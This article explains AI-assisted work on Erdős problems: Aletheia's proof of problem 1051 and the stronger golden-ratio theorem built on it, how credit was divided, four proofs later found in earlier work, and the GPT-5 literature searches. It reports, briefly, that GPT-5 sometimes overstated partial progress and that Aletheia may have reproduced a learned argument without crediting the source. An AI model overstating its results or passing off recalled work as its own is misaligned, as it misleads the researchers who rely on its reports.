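It is also fairly easy to check that the Lean version of the question is the right one. Much like Erdős and Graham's question, the statement in Google DeepMind's library is about whether the sum is irrational when the sequence is strictly increasing and meets the growth condition. It numbers the terms from 0 instead of 1, but this only squares the lower limit or takes its square root, so the limit stays on the same side of 1.

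In the Lean community chat thread *DeepMind's Aletheia Erdos problem*, started by Asher (2026), Barreto said he had pushed hard for the team to use automatic translation into Lean more widely. The team turned the idea down because of the effort needed to check that the statements were formalized correctly. Joseph Myers, another participant, argued that having AIs formalize their own work could help separate the 137 flawed answers from the 63 technically correct ones, though not decide whether a correct answer was interesting. The statement of Problem 1051 was clear and the dispute was about one step of the argument, so a Lean version of the December output would have shown whether that step could be filled in.

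## The stronger theorem built on the proof of problem 1051

Besides posing Problem 1051, Erdős and Graham asked what the strongest theorem of its kind would be. In January 2026, Barreto and colleagues built on Aletheia's solution to give an answer. They proved that a much weaker growth condition is enough and that no weaker condition of the same form would be. They also extended the result to products of three or more neighboring terms.

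In their condition, the golden ratio $\phi = (1+\sqrt5)/2 \approx 1.618$ takes the place of 2. If $a_1 < a_2 < \cdots$ are positive whole numbers and

$$\limsup_{n\to\infty} a_n^{1/\phi^n} = \infty,$$

then $\sum 1/(a_na_{n+1})$ is irrational. The condition says that the numbers $a_n^{1/\phi^n}$ are unbounded. They need not tend to infinity, so the sequence may grow in rare jumps and barely move in between.

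Every sequence in Problem 1051 satisfies this condition. If $a_n \ge c^{2^n}$ with $c > 1$, then $a_n^{1/\phi^n} \ge c^{(2/\phi)^n}$, which grows without limit because $2/\phi$ is about 1.236. The theorem also allows sequences that repeat values, if $a_na_{n+1} \ge n^{1+\tau}$ for some fixed $\tau > 0$. A strictly increasing sequence meets that requirement, since $a_n \ge n$.

### A sequence that only the new theorem covers

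Let $a_n$ be $2^{1.8^n}$ rounded down to a whole number. The sequence begins 3, 9, 56, 1445, and the number of digits in its terms eventually grows by a factor of about 1.8 at each step.

The original condition fails because $a_n^{1/2^n}$ is close to $2^{0.9^n}$, which tends to 1. It is about 1.27 at $n = 10$ and 1.09 at $n = 20$. If the golden ratio replaces the 2 in the exponent $1/2^n$, the values are about 7.5 and 344 and grow without limit, so the sum is irrational by the stronger theorem.

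For growth as steady as this, comparing exponents is enough, and the comparison shows where the golden ratio comes from. Suppose $a_n$ is roughly $L^{\theta^n}$, with $L > 1$ and $\theta > 1$. The product $P_n = a_1\cdots a_n$ is then roughly $L$ to the power $\frac{\theta}{\theta-1}\,\theta^n$. The tail $R_n$, which starts with $1/(a_na_{n+1})$, is roughly $L$ to the power $-(1+\theta)\,\theta^n$. Their product tends to zero if

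$$\frac{\theta}{\theta-1} < 1+\theta, \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad \theta^2 > \theta + 1,$$

which holds exactly when $\theta > \phi$. For $\theta = 1.8$, the two sides of the first inequality are 2.25 and 2.8. For $\theta = 1.5$ they are 3 and 2.5, so the argument fails.

### Rational sums at the golden ratio

At $\theta = \phi$ the two exponents are equal, just as they are for plain reciprocals at $\theta = 2$. Sylvester's sequence showed that plain reciprocals can then have a rational sum. A similar sequence works for products of neighbors:

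$$2,\ 3,\ 5,\ 13,\ 61,\ 781,\ \dots, \qquad a_{n+1} = 2a_1a_2\cdots a_{n-1} + 1.$$

The rule leaves $a_n$ out of the product, so $a_{n+1}$ is roughly $a_na_{n-1}$. The logarithms therefore grow like Fibonacci numbers, and $a_n^{1/\phi^n}$ tends to about 1.449. Since $2P_{n-1} = a_{n+1} - 1$,

$$\frac{1}{a_na_{n+1}} = \frac{1}{2P_n} - \frac{1}{2P_{n+1}}.$$

Everything after the first fraction cancels, so the sum is exactly $\tfrac14$. The first three partial sums, $\tfrac16$, $\tfrac7{30}$ and $\tfrac{97}{390}$, fall short of it by $\tfrac1{12}$, $\tfrac1{60}$ and $\tfrac1{780}$.

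Starting from $a_1 = m$ and using $m$ instead of 2 in the rule gives the sum $1/m^2$. The limit of $a_n^{1/\phi^n}$ is then at least $m^{1/\sqrt5}$, which grows without bound as $m$ increases. So no fixed lower bound on this limit, however large, guarantees an irrational sum.

Barreto and colleagues proved the more precise statement that for every $C > 1$, there is a strictly increasing sequence with a rational sum for which $a_n^{1/\phi^n}$ tends to $C$. Google DeepMind describes the two results together as "essentially" a complete answer in its library of conjectures.

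The condition is the best possible if growth is all we know about the sequence, but many slower-growing sequences also have irrational sums. For example, if $a_n = 2^{n^2}$, the sum's binary expansion has 1s only in places 5, 13, 25, 41 and so on. The runs of zeros between them keep getting longer, so the expansion never becomes periodic.

### Longer products, powers and numerators

For products of $d$ neighboring terms, let $\psi > 1$ be the solution of $\psi^d = \psi^{d-1} + 1$. If $a_1 \le a_2 \le \cdots$ are positive whole numbers and $a_n^{1/\psi^n}$ tends to infinity, then

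$$\sum_{n=1}^\infty \frac{1}{a_na_{n+1}\cdots a_{n+d-1}}$$

is irrational. Conversely, for every $C > 1$ there is a strictly increasing sequence with $a_n^{1/\psi^n}$ tending to $C$ and a rational sum. The required growth falls as the products get longer:

| Terms in each product, $d$ | $\psi$ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.618 |
| 3 | 1.466 |
| 4 | 1.380 |
| 5 | 1.325 |

Erdős's 1975 theorem and variants of Sylvester's sequence already covered the case $d = 1$. Barreto and colleagues believe the rest of the theorem is new.

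Their most general theorem also allows powers and numerators. Choose non-negative whole numbers $w_0, \dots, w_{d-1}$ with $w_{d-1} \ge 1$, and let $W$ be the largest of them. Let $c$ be the unique positive solution of

$$(c-1)\left(w_0 + w_1c + \cdots + w_{d-1}c^{d-1}\right) = W c^{d-1}.$$

Let $a_1 \le a_2 \le \cdots$ and $b_1, b_2, \dots$ be positive whole numbers, and let $D_n$ be the product of the powers $a_{n+i}^{w_i}$ for $i$ from 0 to $d-1$. Suppose that, for some $0 < \eta < \tau$ and every $n$,

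$$b_n \le n^\eta \qquad\text{and}\qquad D_n \ge n^{1+\tau}.$$

If the numbers $a_n^{1/c^n}$ are unbounded, then the fractions $b_n/D_n$ add up to an irrational number. In the original series with $a_n$ strictly increasing, for instance, one could replace every numerator 1 by $\sqrt n$ rounded down.

When some powers exceed 1, there is usually a gap between the growth rates that guarantee an irrational sum and those known to allow a rational one. Let $\tilde c$ be the largest solution of the same equation with $W$ replaced by 1. Barreto and colleagues showed that for every $C > 1$, there is a strictly increasing sequence with $a_n^{1/\tilde c^n}$ tending to $C$ for which the series has a rational sum when every numerator is 1. If all the powers are 0 or 1, then $\tilde c = c$ and the theorem is sharp. For denominators $a_na_{n+2}^2a_{n+3}$, $c$ is about 1.914 and $\tilde c$ about 1.345, and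 the theorems do not settle which growth rates in between allow a rational sum. For some other series, the theorem adds nothing to Erdős's 1975 result. One example is the series with denominators $a_n^2a_{n+1}$, for which $c = 2$.

### What remains of Aletheia's proof

The new proof keeps the first step of Aletheia's, which rules out a rational sum if $P_nR_n$ comes arbitrarily close to zero.

The rest of Aletheia's proof, as Feng and colleagues published it, relies on $a_n^{1/2^n}$ having a limit $L > 1$ to reach a contradiction. For a sequence like $2^{1.8^n}$, $L = 1$, so there is no contradiction. Barreto and colleagues therefore replaced this part with an adaptation of Erdős's 1975 method, which cuts the series just before an unusually large term.

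For products of two terms, let $\mu_n = \log a_n/\phi^n$. By hypothesis, $\mu_n$ is unbounded. Call $N$ a *peak* if $\mu_{N+1}$ exceeds the largest of $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_N$ by more than a factor of $1 + 1/N^2$. There are infinitely many peaks. Otherwise, from some point on, the running maximum would grow by a factor of at most $1 + 1/n^2$ at each step. The product of these factors is less than 4, so $\mu_n$ would be bounded. Erdős credited this trick to Émile Borel.

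Now compare $P_N$ with the first denominator of the tail at a peak. Let $M$ be the largest of $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_N$. Then

$$\log\frac{P_N}{a_Na_{N+1}} = \sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\phi^k\mu_k - \phi^{N+1}\mu_{N+1} \le \phi^{N+1}(M - \mu_{N+1}),$$

because $\phi + \phi^2 + \cdots + \phi^{N-1}$ is less than $\phi^{N+1}$. At a peak, the right side is less than $-\log a_{N+1}/(N^2+1)$. Since $\log a_{N+1}$ grows exponentially along the peaks, dividing it by $N^2+1$ hardly matters, and $P_N/(a_Na_{N+1})$ tends to zero.

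This controls only the first fraction of the tail. The sequence may barely grow after a jump, and the later fractions could then add up to much more. The proof deals with them in three cases:

- If $a_Na_{N+1}$ exceeds a large fixed power of $P_N$ infinitely often, a crude bound on the tail is enough. For strictly increasing sequences, Aletheia's cancelling sum gives such a bound. The general theorem needs another estimate because its sequences can repeat values and its numerators can grow.
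- If $a_n \ge e^n$ for every $n$, the whole tail is larger than its first fraction by at most a logarithmic factor, so cutting at a peak works.
- Otherwise, the sequence falls below $e^n$ infinitely often. Take a distant peak $R$, and let $P$ be the last position before it where $a_P < e^P$. The first $P$ terms multiply to at most $e^{P^2}$, which is small enough to ignore. The proof cuts the series at a peak $Q$ between $P$ and $R$, measured only against the terms from $P$ onward. The estimate for $a_n \ge e^n$ handles the fractions up to $R$, and the enormous size of $a_{R+1}$ makes the crude bound sufficient beyond it.

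A separate proof, with no counterpart in Aletheia's, shows that rational sums exist for every $C$. It lets each $a_n$ range over an interval of whole numbers near $C^{\phi^n}$, wide enough that later terms can always make up for changing an earlier one by 1. The possible sums then fill intervals of the number line, each of which contains a rational number. The proof does not identify the sequence that produces a rational sum.

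### Who did what

The paper begins with a declaration of AI use that describes the work in stages:

| Contribution | Credited to |
|---|---|
| Answer to Problem 1051 | Aletheia |
| Weaker growth condition and products of $d$ terms | The human authors |
| Version with powers, assuming $a_n^{1/c^n}$ tends to infinity | Gemini Deep Think, which proved it jointly with Aletheia |
| Sequences with rational sums for products of $d$ terms | The human authors |
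| Upper limit in place of a limit, numerators $b_n$, and rational sums for series with powers | The human authors |

The human authors wrote the whole paper themselves. They saw that Aletheia's original output left room for a stronger result because it used rough estimates such as $1.7 < 2$. The version that Feng and colleagues published came from a later run and contains no such estimate, so the original output is probably the one from December.

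Feng and colleagues also published a "human-AI interaction card" for it, a short table of what people asked and what each model returned. According to the card, the authors proved the result for products of $d$ terms and then asked for a "meaningful, interesting generalization", and Deep Think proposed the version with powers.

The card credits the AI with less of the proof than the declaration does. It describes Deep Think's supporting argument as "non-rigorous heuristics", lists the rigorous proof among the human contributions, and does not mention Aletheia after its first answer. Both accounts may be right if the models proved the narrower version and the card's "rigorous proof" refers to the proof of the final theorem. But the card clearly simplifies what happened. Feng and colleagues call the interactions clean enough for a card, yet found them "too messy to replicate exactly" when they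 tested whether Deep Think could reproduce the AI's contribution without Aletheia. They report that it "essentially succeeded".

The clearest AI contribution beyond the original solution is therefore the formulation with powers. The strongest version of the theorem depended on people who knew Erdős's 1975 paper. Four of the five authors had worked on the 700-problem run. The fifth, Vjekoslav Kovač of the University of Zagreb, had already written with Tao about irrational sums. Feng and colleagues rate the paper as a human-AI collaboration of publishable quality.

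### Publication and later work

According to Kovač's publication list, the paper has since appeared in volume 58 (2026) of the *Bulletin of the London Mathematical Society*, a refereed journal.

Barreto's Lean proof covers the original problem, not the general theorems. As of November 2026, Kovač's list shows Lean verifications for seven of the ten papers that follow this one, but none for this paper. The list also doesn't include a sequel.

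Some Lean users first heard of Aletheia through the preprint. Asher started the Lean community thread by linking to it on 31 January, and another participant added the paper on the 700 problems three days later. Asher then criticized working on problems one at a time because it involves little of the theory-building that mathematicians do. The preprint is a partial exception, since one answer led to a general theorem and a matching limit on how far that theorem can be extended, although much of the method dates from 1975.

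## Four correct proofs that turned out not to be new

Aletheia also wrote correct proofs for problems 397, 659, 935 and 1089, but people later found essentially the same mathematics in earlier work. The sources were an exam for school students, a blog post, a comment on Bloom's site and a remark in a 1981 paper. Feng and colleagues give all the credit to the earlier authors. They still separate these four answers from answers that only cite a published solution, because writing a proof is better evidence of what Aletheia can do. How much better depends on whether the model worked out the proof or remembered it, and the evidence on that differs from problem to problem.

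### Problem 397: products of central binomial coefficients

The central binomial coefficient $C_m = \binom{2m}{m}$ is the number of ways to choose $m$ things from $2m$. The first six are 2, 6, 20, 70, 252 and 924. In their 1980 problem book, Erdős and Graham asked whether there are only finitely many ways for two products of these numbers to be equal, if no $m$ occurs more than once on either side or on both. Aletheia showed that there are infinitely many. For every whole number $k \ge 3$,

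$$C_k \cdot C_{2k-2} \cdot C_{8k^2-8k+2} \;=\; C_{k-1} \cdot C_{2k} \cdot C_{8k^2-8k+1}.$$

With $k = 3$, the left side uses 3, 4 and 50, and the right side uses 2, 6 and 49. The numbers $C_{50}$ and $C_{49}$ are enormous, but only their ratio matters. The ratio of two neighboring coefficients is always

$$\frac{C_x}{C_{x-1}} = \frac{2(2x-1)}{x} = 4 - \frac2x,$$

so $C_{50}/C_{49} = 4 - \tfrac{2}{50} = 3.96$. The remaining factors are $C_3C_4 = 20 \cdot 70 = 1400$ on the left and $C_2C_6 = 6 \cdot 924 = 5544$ on the right, and $5544/1400$ is also 3.96.

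The same thing happens for every $k$. Applying the ratio formula to the four smaller coefficients gives

$$\frac{C_{k-1}\,C_{2k}}{C_k\,C_{2k-2}} = \frac{(4k-1)(4k-3)}{(2k-1)^2} = 4 - \frac{1}{(2k-1)^2}.$$

This equals $4 - 2/x$ for $x = 2(2k-1)^2 = 8k^2 - 8k + 2$, so the ratio $C_x/C_{x-1}$ makes up the difference exactly. The identity also holds for $k = 2$, but this case is excluded from the question because $k$ and $2k-2$ are then equal.

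After the December run, other people found the solution independently with GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic that writes proofs in Lean. Only later did the earlier source come to light. It is a problem from the 2012 test that selected China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad, as posted on the forum Art of Problem Solving by yunxiu and littletush, in *China Team Selection Test 2012*. The students had to prove that there are infinitely many pairs of finite sets $A$ and $B$ of positive whole numbers, with no number in common, for which

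$$\frac{\prod_{i \in A} C_i}{\prod_{j \in B} C_j} = 2012.$$

Erdős and Graham's question has 1 where the exam problem has 2012, but this makes little difference. Since $C_1C_5 = 504$ and $C_{252}/C_{251} = 503/126$, the sets $\{1, 5, 252\}$ and $\{251\}$ give exactly 2012. For any $k \ge 254$, adding the three numbers from the left side of Aletheia's identity to the first set and the three from the right side to the second leaves the ratio unchanged. So anyone who knows the identity needs only one numerical example to solve the exam problem. Feng and colleagues describe the two questions as essentially identical, and they were amused that someone in the forum thread called the exam problem "too easy".

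That thread had been public for more than 13 years when Aletheia ran, so the model may have learned the identity in training. The second AI solution doesn't show whether it did, because GPT-5.2 Pro may have learned the identity from the same thread. But the exam was for talented teenagers working without references, and Aletheia's base system had already reached gold-medal standard on problems of this kind, so Aletheia could plausibly have found the identity by itself.

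### Problem 659: few distances, but no squares

Erdős posed Problem 659 in the same 1997 paper as problems 652 and 654. The square grid of $n$ points from his 1946 result has at most on the order of $n/\sqrt{\log n}$ distinct distances, but it contains squares, whose four corners determine only two distances, the side and the diagonal. Erdős asked whether some other set of $n$ points satisfies the same bound while every four of its points determine at least three distances.

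Aletheia's answer was yes. It replaced the square grid by a slanted one, the lattice of points

$$m\,(1, 0) + k\left(\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt7}{2}\right),$$

where $m$ and $k$ are whole numbers, positive, negative or zero. If points in the plane represent complex numbers, the second vector is $(1+\sqrt{-7})/2$. The squared distance from the origin to a lattice point is

$$\left(m + \tfrac k2\right)^2 + \tfrac74 k^2 = m^2 + mk + 2k^2,$$

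which is always a whole number. The difference of two lattice points is again a lattice point, so every squared distance within the lattice has this form.

The values begin 1, 2, 4, 7, 8, 9, 11, 14, 16 and slowly become rarer. Paul Bernays proved in 1912 that such an expression takes approximately a constant times $X/\sqrt{\log X}$ values up to $X$. Aletheia took the $n$ lattice points nearest the origin. The squared distances between these points are at most a constant times $n$, so Bernays's theorem gives the required bound on the number of distances.

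The remaining case is sets of four points. Four points in the plane cannot all be the same distance apart, so Aletheia only had to exclude sets with exactly two distances. Such a set can have only six shapes. Four of them contain an equilateral triangle, such as the rhombus made of two equilateral triangles that share a side. The other two are the square and the trapezoid formed by four corners of a regular pentagon.

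Rotating one side of a square by 90 degrees gives the next side, and in the complex plane this rotation is multiplication by $i$. If the lattice contained a square, $i$ would therefore be the quotient of two lattice points. Every such quotient has the form $a + b\sqrt{-7}$ with $a$ and $b$ rational, and $i$ does not have this form. An equilateral triangle would require a rotation by 60 degrees, which is multiplication by $(1 \pm \sqrt{-3})/2$, and this number does not have the form either.

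In a regular pentagon, the diagonal is the golden ratio times as long as the side. The ratio of their squares is $(3+\sqrt5)/2$, which is irrational, while the ratio of two whole numbers is rational, so the trapezoid cannot occur in the lattice. The smallest parallelogram in the lattice has sides 1 and $\sqrt2$ and diagonals $\sqrt2$ and 2, which makes exactly three distances, the minimum the condition allows.

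While checking the literature, Feng and colleagues found most of this in a July 2014 post on the mathematician Adam Sheffer's blog. The argument there, by Sheffer and Ben Lund, uses a different lattice, the square grid stretched by a factor of $\sqrt2$ in one direction. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 659*, a page in its Lean library of conjectures, traces that lattice to a 2006 paper in which Pieter Moree and Robert Osburn proved the bound on the number of distances. Lund and Sheffer found the lattice independently and noted that it contains no squares or equilateral triangles.

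That excludes five of the six shapes, but the post does not discuss the pentagon trapezoid. One sentence closes the gap, because the argument about rational ratios works in any lattice whose squared distances are whole numbers, including the square grid. Erdős could probably have supplied that sentence himself, since he and Peter Fishburn noted the six shapes in a paper published in 1996.

Benjamin Grayzel of Dartmouth College closed the same gap in a separate solution submitted to Bloom's site on 13 January 2026. *Solution to a Problem of Erdős Concerning Distances and Points* (Grayzel, 2026) uses the stretched grid, where every squared distance has the form $u^2 + 2v^2$, and again applies Bernays's theorem. The central idea came from Gemini 3.0, and GPT-5.2 helped with drafting and proof strategies. Boris Alexeev then formalized the proof in Lean with Aristotle.

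Tao pointed Grayzel to the work of Sheffer and of Moree and Osburn. In a later account, *erdos 659*, Grayzel concedes that the gap was much smaller than it had first seemed, a minor case that no one had caught, and that the result matters little by itself. To Grayzel's knowledge, the note is nevertheless the first complete solution. Aletheia's proof also covers the trapezoid and dates from early December, but Feng and colleagues did not publish it until 29 January.

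Problem 659 is an awkward fit among the independent rediscoveries because the earlier human argument that the team found was incomplete. Aletheia's proof could generously be counted as the first full solution. Feng and colleagues did not claim that, which seems fair because the only new step is so short.

According to its logs, Aletheia did not open Sheffer's post. It also used a different lattice and handled a case that the post omits, so it cannot have copied the post word for word. But Grayzel's solution shows that a Gemini model could combine the stretched grid with Bernays's theorem, as a paper published in 2006 had done. Aletheia's base model belongs to the same family and may have learned the approach from that paper or the post, then changed the lattice.

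### Problem 935: the powerful part of consecutive numbers

The *powerful part* $Q(n)$ of a whole number $n$ is what remains of its prime factorization after removing every prime that occurs only once. For example, $360 = 2^3 \cdot 3^2 \cdot 5$, so $Q(360) = 2^3 \cdot 3^2 = 72$. A number is *powerful* if nothing needs removing, as with 8, 9 and 72.

In a 1976 paper, Erdős asked three questions about the powerful part of a product of consecutive numbers, $n(n+1)\cdots(n+\ell)$. The first is whether it stays below $n^{2+\varepsilon}$ for every $\varepsilon > 0$ once $n$ is large. The second, for products of at least three numbers, is whether its ratio to $n^2$ can be arbitrarily large. The third, also for at least three numbers, is whether the powerful part is always negligible compared with $n^{\ell+1}$, the approximate size of the whole product. Aletheia correctly answered yes to the second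 question. Feng and colleagues remark that the abc conjecture, a statement about the prime factors of two numbers and their sum, would imply a positive answer to the third.

Three consecutive numbers are enough for the second question, since a longer product is a multiple of the first three factors and has a powerful part at least as large. With $n = 8$, the numbers are 8, 9 and 10, and the first two are powerful, so they already contribute about $n^2$. The product is $720 = 2^4 \cdot 3^2 \cdot 5$, with powerful part 144, and $144/8^2 = 2.25$. A large ratio requires two consecutive powerful numbers followed by a number with a large powerful part.

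Consecutive powerful pairs come from a *Pell equation*, an equation of the form $x^2 - Dy^2 = 1$ to solve in whole numbers. Aletheia used

$$x^2 - 8y^2 = 1$$

and put $n = 8y^2$, so that $n + 1 = x^2$. Both numbers are powerful. The solutions $(x,y) = (3,1)$, $(17,6)$ and $(99,35)$ give the pairs 8 and 9, 288 and 289, and 9,800 and 9,801. This step was old. According to primereboot's *Problem #364*, a copy of another entry on Bloom's site, Erdős had asked Kurt Mahler whether there are infinitely many consecutive powerful pairs, and Mahler immediately pointed to this equation.

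The third number is $n + 2 = x^2 + 1$. For 288, 289 and 290, the third number adds only a factor of 2, and the ratio is about 2.007. So Aletheia looked for solutions in which $x^2 + 1$ is divisible by the square of a large prime.

All the positive solutions come from powers of $\alpha = 3 + \sqrt8$, through the formula $x_k + y_k\sqrt8 = \alpha^k$. Take a prime $p$ that leaves remainder 5 on division by 8, such as 5, 13 or 29. A standard calculation shows that

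$$\alpha^{(p+1)/2} \equiv -1 \pmod p,$$

meaning that the two sides differ by a multiple of $p$. Raising both sides to the power $p$ strengthens this to a statement about $p^2$:

$$\alpha^M \equiv -1 \pmod{p^2}, \qquad M = \frac{p(p+1)}{2}.$$

Since $M$ is odd, $k = (M+1)/2$ is a whole number, and $\alpha^{2k} = \alpha^M\alpha \equiv -\alpha$. The formula $2x_k = \alpha^k + \alpha^{-k}$ then gives

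$$4x_k^2 = \alpha^{2k} + \alpha^{-2k} + 2 \equiv -(\alpha + \alpha^{-1}) + 2 = -6 + 2 = -4 \pmod{p^2}.$$

Dividing by 4 shows that $x_k^2 + 1$ is a multiple of $p^2$.

For $p = 5$, this gives $M = 15$ and $k = 8$. The eighth solution has $x_8 = 665{,}857$, and

$$x_8^2 + 1 = 443{,}365{,}544{,}450 = 25 \cdot 17{,}734{,}621{,}778.$$

The ratio to $n^2$ is therefore more than 25. Infinitely many primes $p$ are of this kind, and each one makes the ratio exceed $p^2$ for some $n$, so the ratio has no upper limit. Feng and colleagues changed only the presentation of the proof. They consider the argument a graduate student exercise that is certainly well known to experts.

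When they posted their paper on 29 January 2026, they still counted this result as new. Wouter van Doorn then pointed them to his comment of 20 November 2025 on the site's page for a different problem, number 367. That problem concerns the product of the powerful parts of several consecutive numbers, rather than the powerful part of their product. According to primereboot, which also copied this entry, van Doorn showed that for three numbers the product of the powerful parts is at least a constant times $n^2 \log n$ infinitely often.

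This also settles the second question of Problem 935, because $Q(ab)$ is never smaller than $Q(a)Q(b)$. The construction and the growth rate are the same as Aletheia's. In Aletheia's proof, $k$ is about $p^2/4$ and $n$ is roughly $\alpha^{2k}/4$, so $\log n$ is approximately $0.88\,p^2$. The extra factor of $p^2$ is therefore a constant times $\log n$, though Aletheia did not state this.

On 5 February, Feng and colleagues reclassified the result as an independent rediscovery. Bloom's site already contained the answer under another problem number, but the specialists who checked Aletheia's proof had not connected the two problems.

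Aletheia could have found the comment in a web search, since van Doorn had posted it 12 days before the run began. The team searched the logs of the attempt and confirmed that the agent had not opened the page for Problem 367. The comment also appeared after the base model's knowledge cutoff, so it could not have been in the training data. Aletheia is therefore very unlikely to have taken the proof from van Doorn. It may still have learned the proof's ingredients elsewhere, since Mahler's pairs and the arithmetic of Pell equations are standard material.

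### Problem 1089: distinct distances in many dimensions

Problem 1089 extends the study of distinct distances from the plane to spaces of any dimension $d$. Let $g_d(n)$ be the smallest number such that any $g_d(n)$ points in $d$-dimensional space have at least $n$ distinct distances among them. In the plane, the five corners of a regular pentagon have only two distances, while any six points have at least three, so $g_2(3) = 6$. In three-dimensional space, the six corners of a regular octahedron have only two distances, while any seven points have at least three, so $g_3(3) = 7$.

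The question is whether $g_d(n)/d^{\,n-1}$ approaches a limit as the dimension $d$ grows and $n$ stays fixed. Erdős published it in 1975, and primereboot's *Problem #1089* attributes it to Kelly. Erdős considered it easy to show that $g_d(n)$ is at least a constant times $d^{\,n-1}$. He and Ernst Straus had an upper bound of the form $c^{\,d^{1-b}}$, where $c$ and $b > 0$ are constants and $b$ depends on $n$. For fixed $n$, this bound grows faster than any power of $d$.

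Aletheia proved that for $n \ge 2$ the limit exists and equals

$$\lim_{d\to\infty}\frac{g_d(n)}{d^{\,n-1}} = \frac{1}{(n-1)!}.$$

The number $g_d(n)$ is one more than the size of the largest set with at most $n - 1$ distinct distances. Aletheia proved upper and lower bounds on that size.

For the lower bound, take all points in $(d+1)$-dimensional space that have exactly $s$ coordinates equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. The coordinates of each point add up to $s$, so all the points lie in a flat $d$-dimensional slice. If two different points both have a 1 in exactly $j$ positions, the squared distance between them is $2(s-j)$. Since $j$ can be $0, 1, \dots, s-1$, there are at most $s$ different distances. There are $\binom{d+1}{s}$ such points. For $d = 3$ and $s = 2$, they are the six corners of an octahedron.

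The upper bound is a theorem that Eiichi Bannai, Etsuko Bannai and Dennis Stanton published in 1983. They proved that a set with at most $s$ distances in $d$-dimensional space has at most $\binom{d+s}{s}$ points. Together, the bounds give

$$\binom{d+1}{s} + 1 \;\le\; g_d(n) \;\le\; \binom{d+s}{s} + 1.$$

When $d$ is large, both binomial coefficients are close to $d^s/s!$, which gives the limit. For $n = 3$ and $d = 100$, the bounds are 5,051 and 5,152. Dividing by $100^2$ gives 0.5051 and 0.5152, close to the limit of $\tfrac12$.

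The hard part of the proof is the theorem from 1983. Aletheia cited it and also sketched its proof, and Feng and colleagues replaced the sketch with the citation. Their experts later found the answer to Erdős's question in a remark in a 1981 paper by Bannai and Bannai, who seem not to have known that it answered his question. *AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math* (Howlett, 2026) credits Gemini with finding the remark. By the team's account, people found it, and Aletheia never accessed the 1981 paper in its reasoning trace.

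But the trace mentions the 1983 paper many times, and that paper is the sequel to the 1981 one. Both appeared in the journal *Combinatorica* under the same title, with "II" added to the second. Although Problem 1089 counts as an independent rediscovery, Feng and colleagues call it "a very likely case" of subconscious plagiarism, their term for a model reproducing an argument it learned in training without crediting the source.

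They do not raise this suspicion about Problem 935, where van Doorn's comment came too late for the base model to have learned it. Bannai and Bannai's remark had been in print for more than 40 years, so the model could easily have learned it from the 1981 paper or from later work that repeats it.

Aletheia may also have derived the limit on its own. The lower bound uses a standard example, and the limit follows from the two bounds in a few lines of algebra. Because the missing step is so short, Aletheia would write nearly the same proof whether it derived the step or recalled it.

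The model could also have been exposed to the sources for problems 397 and 659, since the exam thread and Sheffer's post were both online long before the run. Feng and colleagues report no sign in the logs that it had been exposed to either source or to closely related work. For Problem 1089, the repeated references to the sequel show that the model had been exposed to the Bannais' work on exactly this question.

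## Five answers found in published papers

Aletheia pointed to earlier work that had settled problems 333, 591, 705, 992 and 1105. Feng and colleagues claim no novelty for these answers and shortened most of them to little more than a citation. The answers are mainly useful for correcting Bloom's list, and GPT-5 had supplied ten corrections of the same kind two months earlier.

### The GPT-5 searches of October 2025

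According to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, the GPT-5 searches began when Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, was browsing Bloom's site and thought Problem 339 looked too easy to be open. The problem concerns a set of whole numbers such that every large enough number is a sum of at most $r$ of its members. The question is whether the sums of exactly $r$ different members must make up a positive share of all whole numbers.

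Erdős and Graham asked this in 1980 in a work of about 100 pages that contains many other problems and has roughly 700 citations. Checking those citations by hand would have taken a very long time. Sawhney gave GPT-5 Pro a screenshot of the problem's page, and the model found the solution on the first query.

Sawhney and Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, then ran the same kind of search on every problem marked open. Each prompt contained a link or a screenshot and told GPT-5 to look for a solution or partial progress even though the problem was marked open. Besides the ten published solutions, Bubeck and colleagues report notable partial results on ten more problems. They saw no invented references, though GPT-5 sometimes overstated partial progress.

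In a post about the results, Sellke wrote that the 10 problems were "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then called them "previously unsolved" and said they had been open for decades, according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found papers Bloom didn't know about. Nusca (2025), in *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*, adds that Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, called the episode embarrassing. Weil's post soon disappeared, and OpenAI staff who had spread it apologized.

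### Problem 333: Erdős had already answered it

Problem 333 is about a set $A$ of whole numbers with density zero, meaning that its share of the numbers up to $N$ shrinks to zero as $N$ grows. Erdős and Graham asked in 1980 whether there is always a set $B$ such that every member of $A$ is a sum of two members of $B$, and the number of members of $B$ up to $N$, divided by $\sqrt N$, tends to zero.

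If $B$ has $m$ members, there are at most $m(m+1)/2$ sums of two members, so obtaining every whole number up to $N$ takes at least about $\sqrt{2N}$ members. Erdős and Donald Newman proved in a 1977 paper that fewer are enough to obtain the square numbers, which are a sparse set. Theorem 2 of the same paper implies that not every sparse set can be obtained with so few, so the answer to Problem 333 is no, but Erdős and Graham seem to have overlooked it, according to *Problem #333*, a copy of the entry on Bloom's site.

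The theorem says that for almost every set of $n$ numbers up to $N$, the set $B$ must have at least

$$\min\left(\frac{n}{\log N},\ \frac{\sqrt N}{2}\right)$$

members. Counting shows why. There are at most about $N^m$ sets $B$ with $m$ members up to $N$. If $m$ is below $\sqrt N/2$, each has at most about $N/8$ sums, so those sums contain only about one in $8^n$ of the possible sets of $n$ numbers. If $m$ is also below $n/\log N$, then $N^m$ is less than $e^n$. All these sets $B$ together therefore cover a fraction of at most about $(e/8)^n$, which is tiny for large $n$.

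This is a statement about finite sets, while Erdős and Graham asked about an infinite one. An infinite set can be built by choosing numbers $N_1, N_2, \dots$ that grow very fast and placing one of the typical, difficult sets, with about $N_k^{0.6}$ members, between each $N_k$ and $2N_k$. The resulting set has density zero. For large $k$, the second of the two bounds is smaller, so $B$ needs at least about $0.7\sqrt{N_k}$ members up to $2N_k$. Erdős and Newman only mentioned this step in passing, and Feng and colleagues supplied the details. Aletheia had retold the 1977 argument at length and cited the paper only in its last line.

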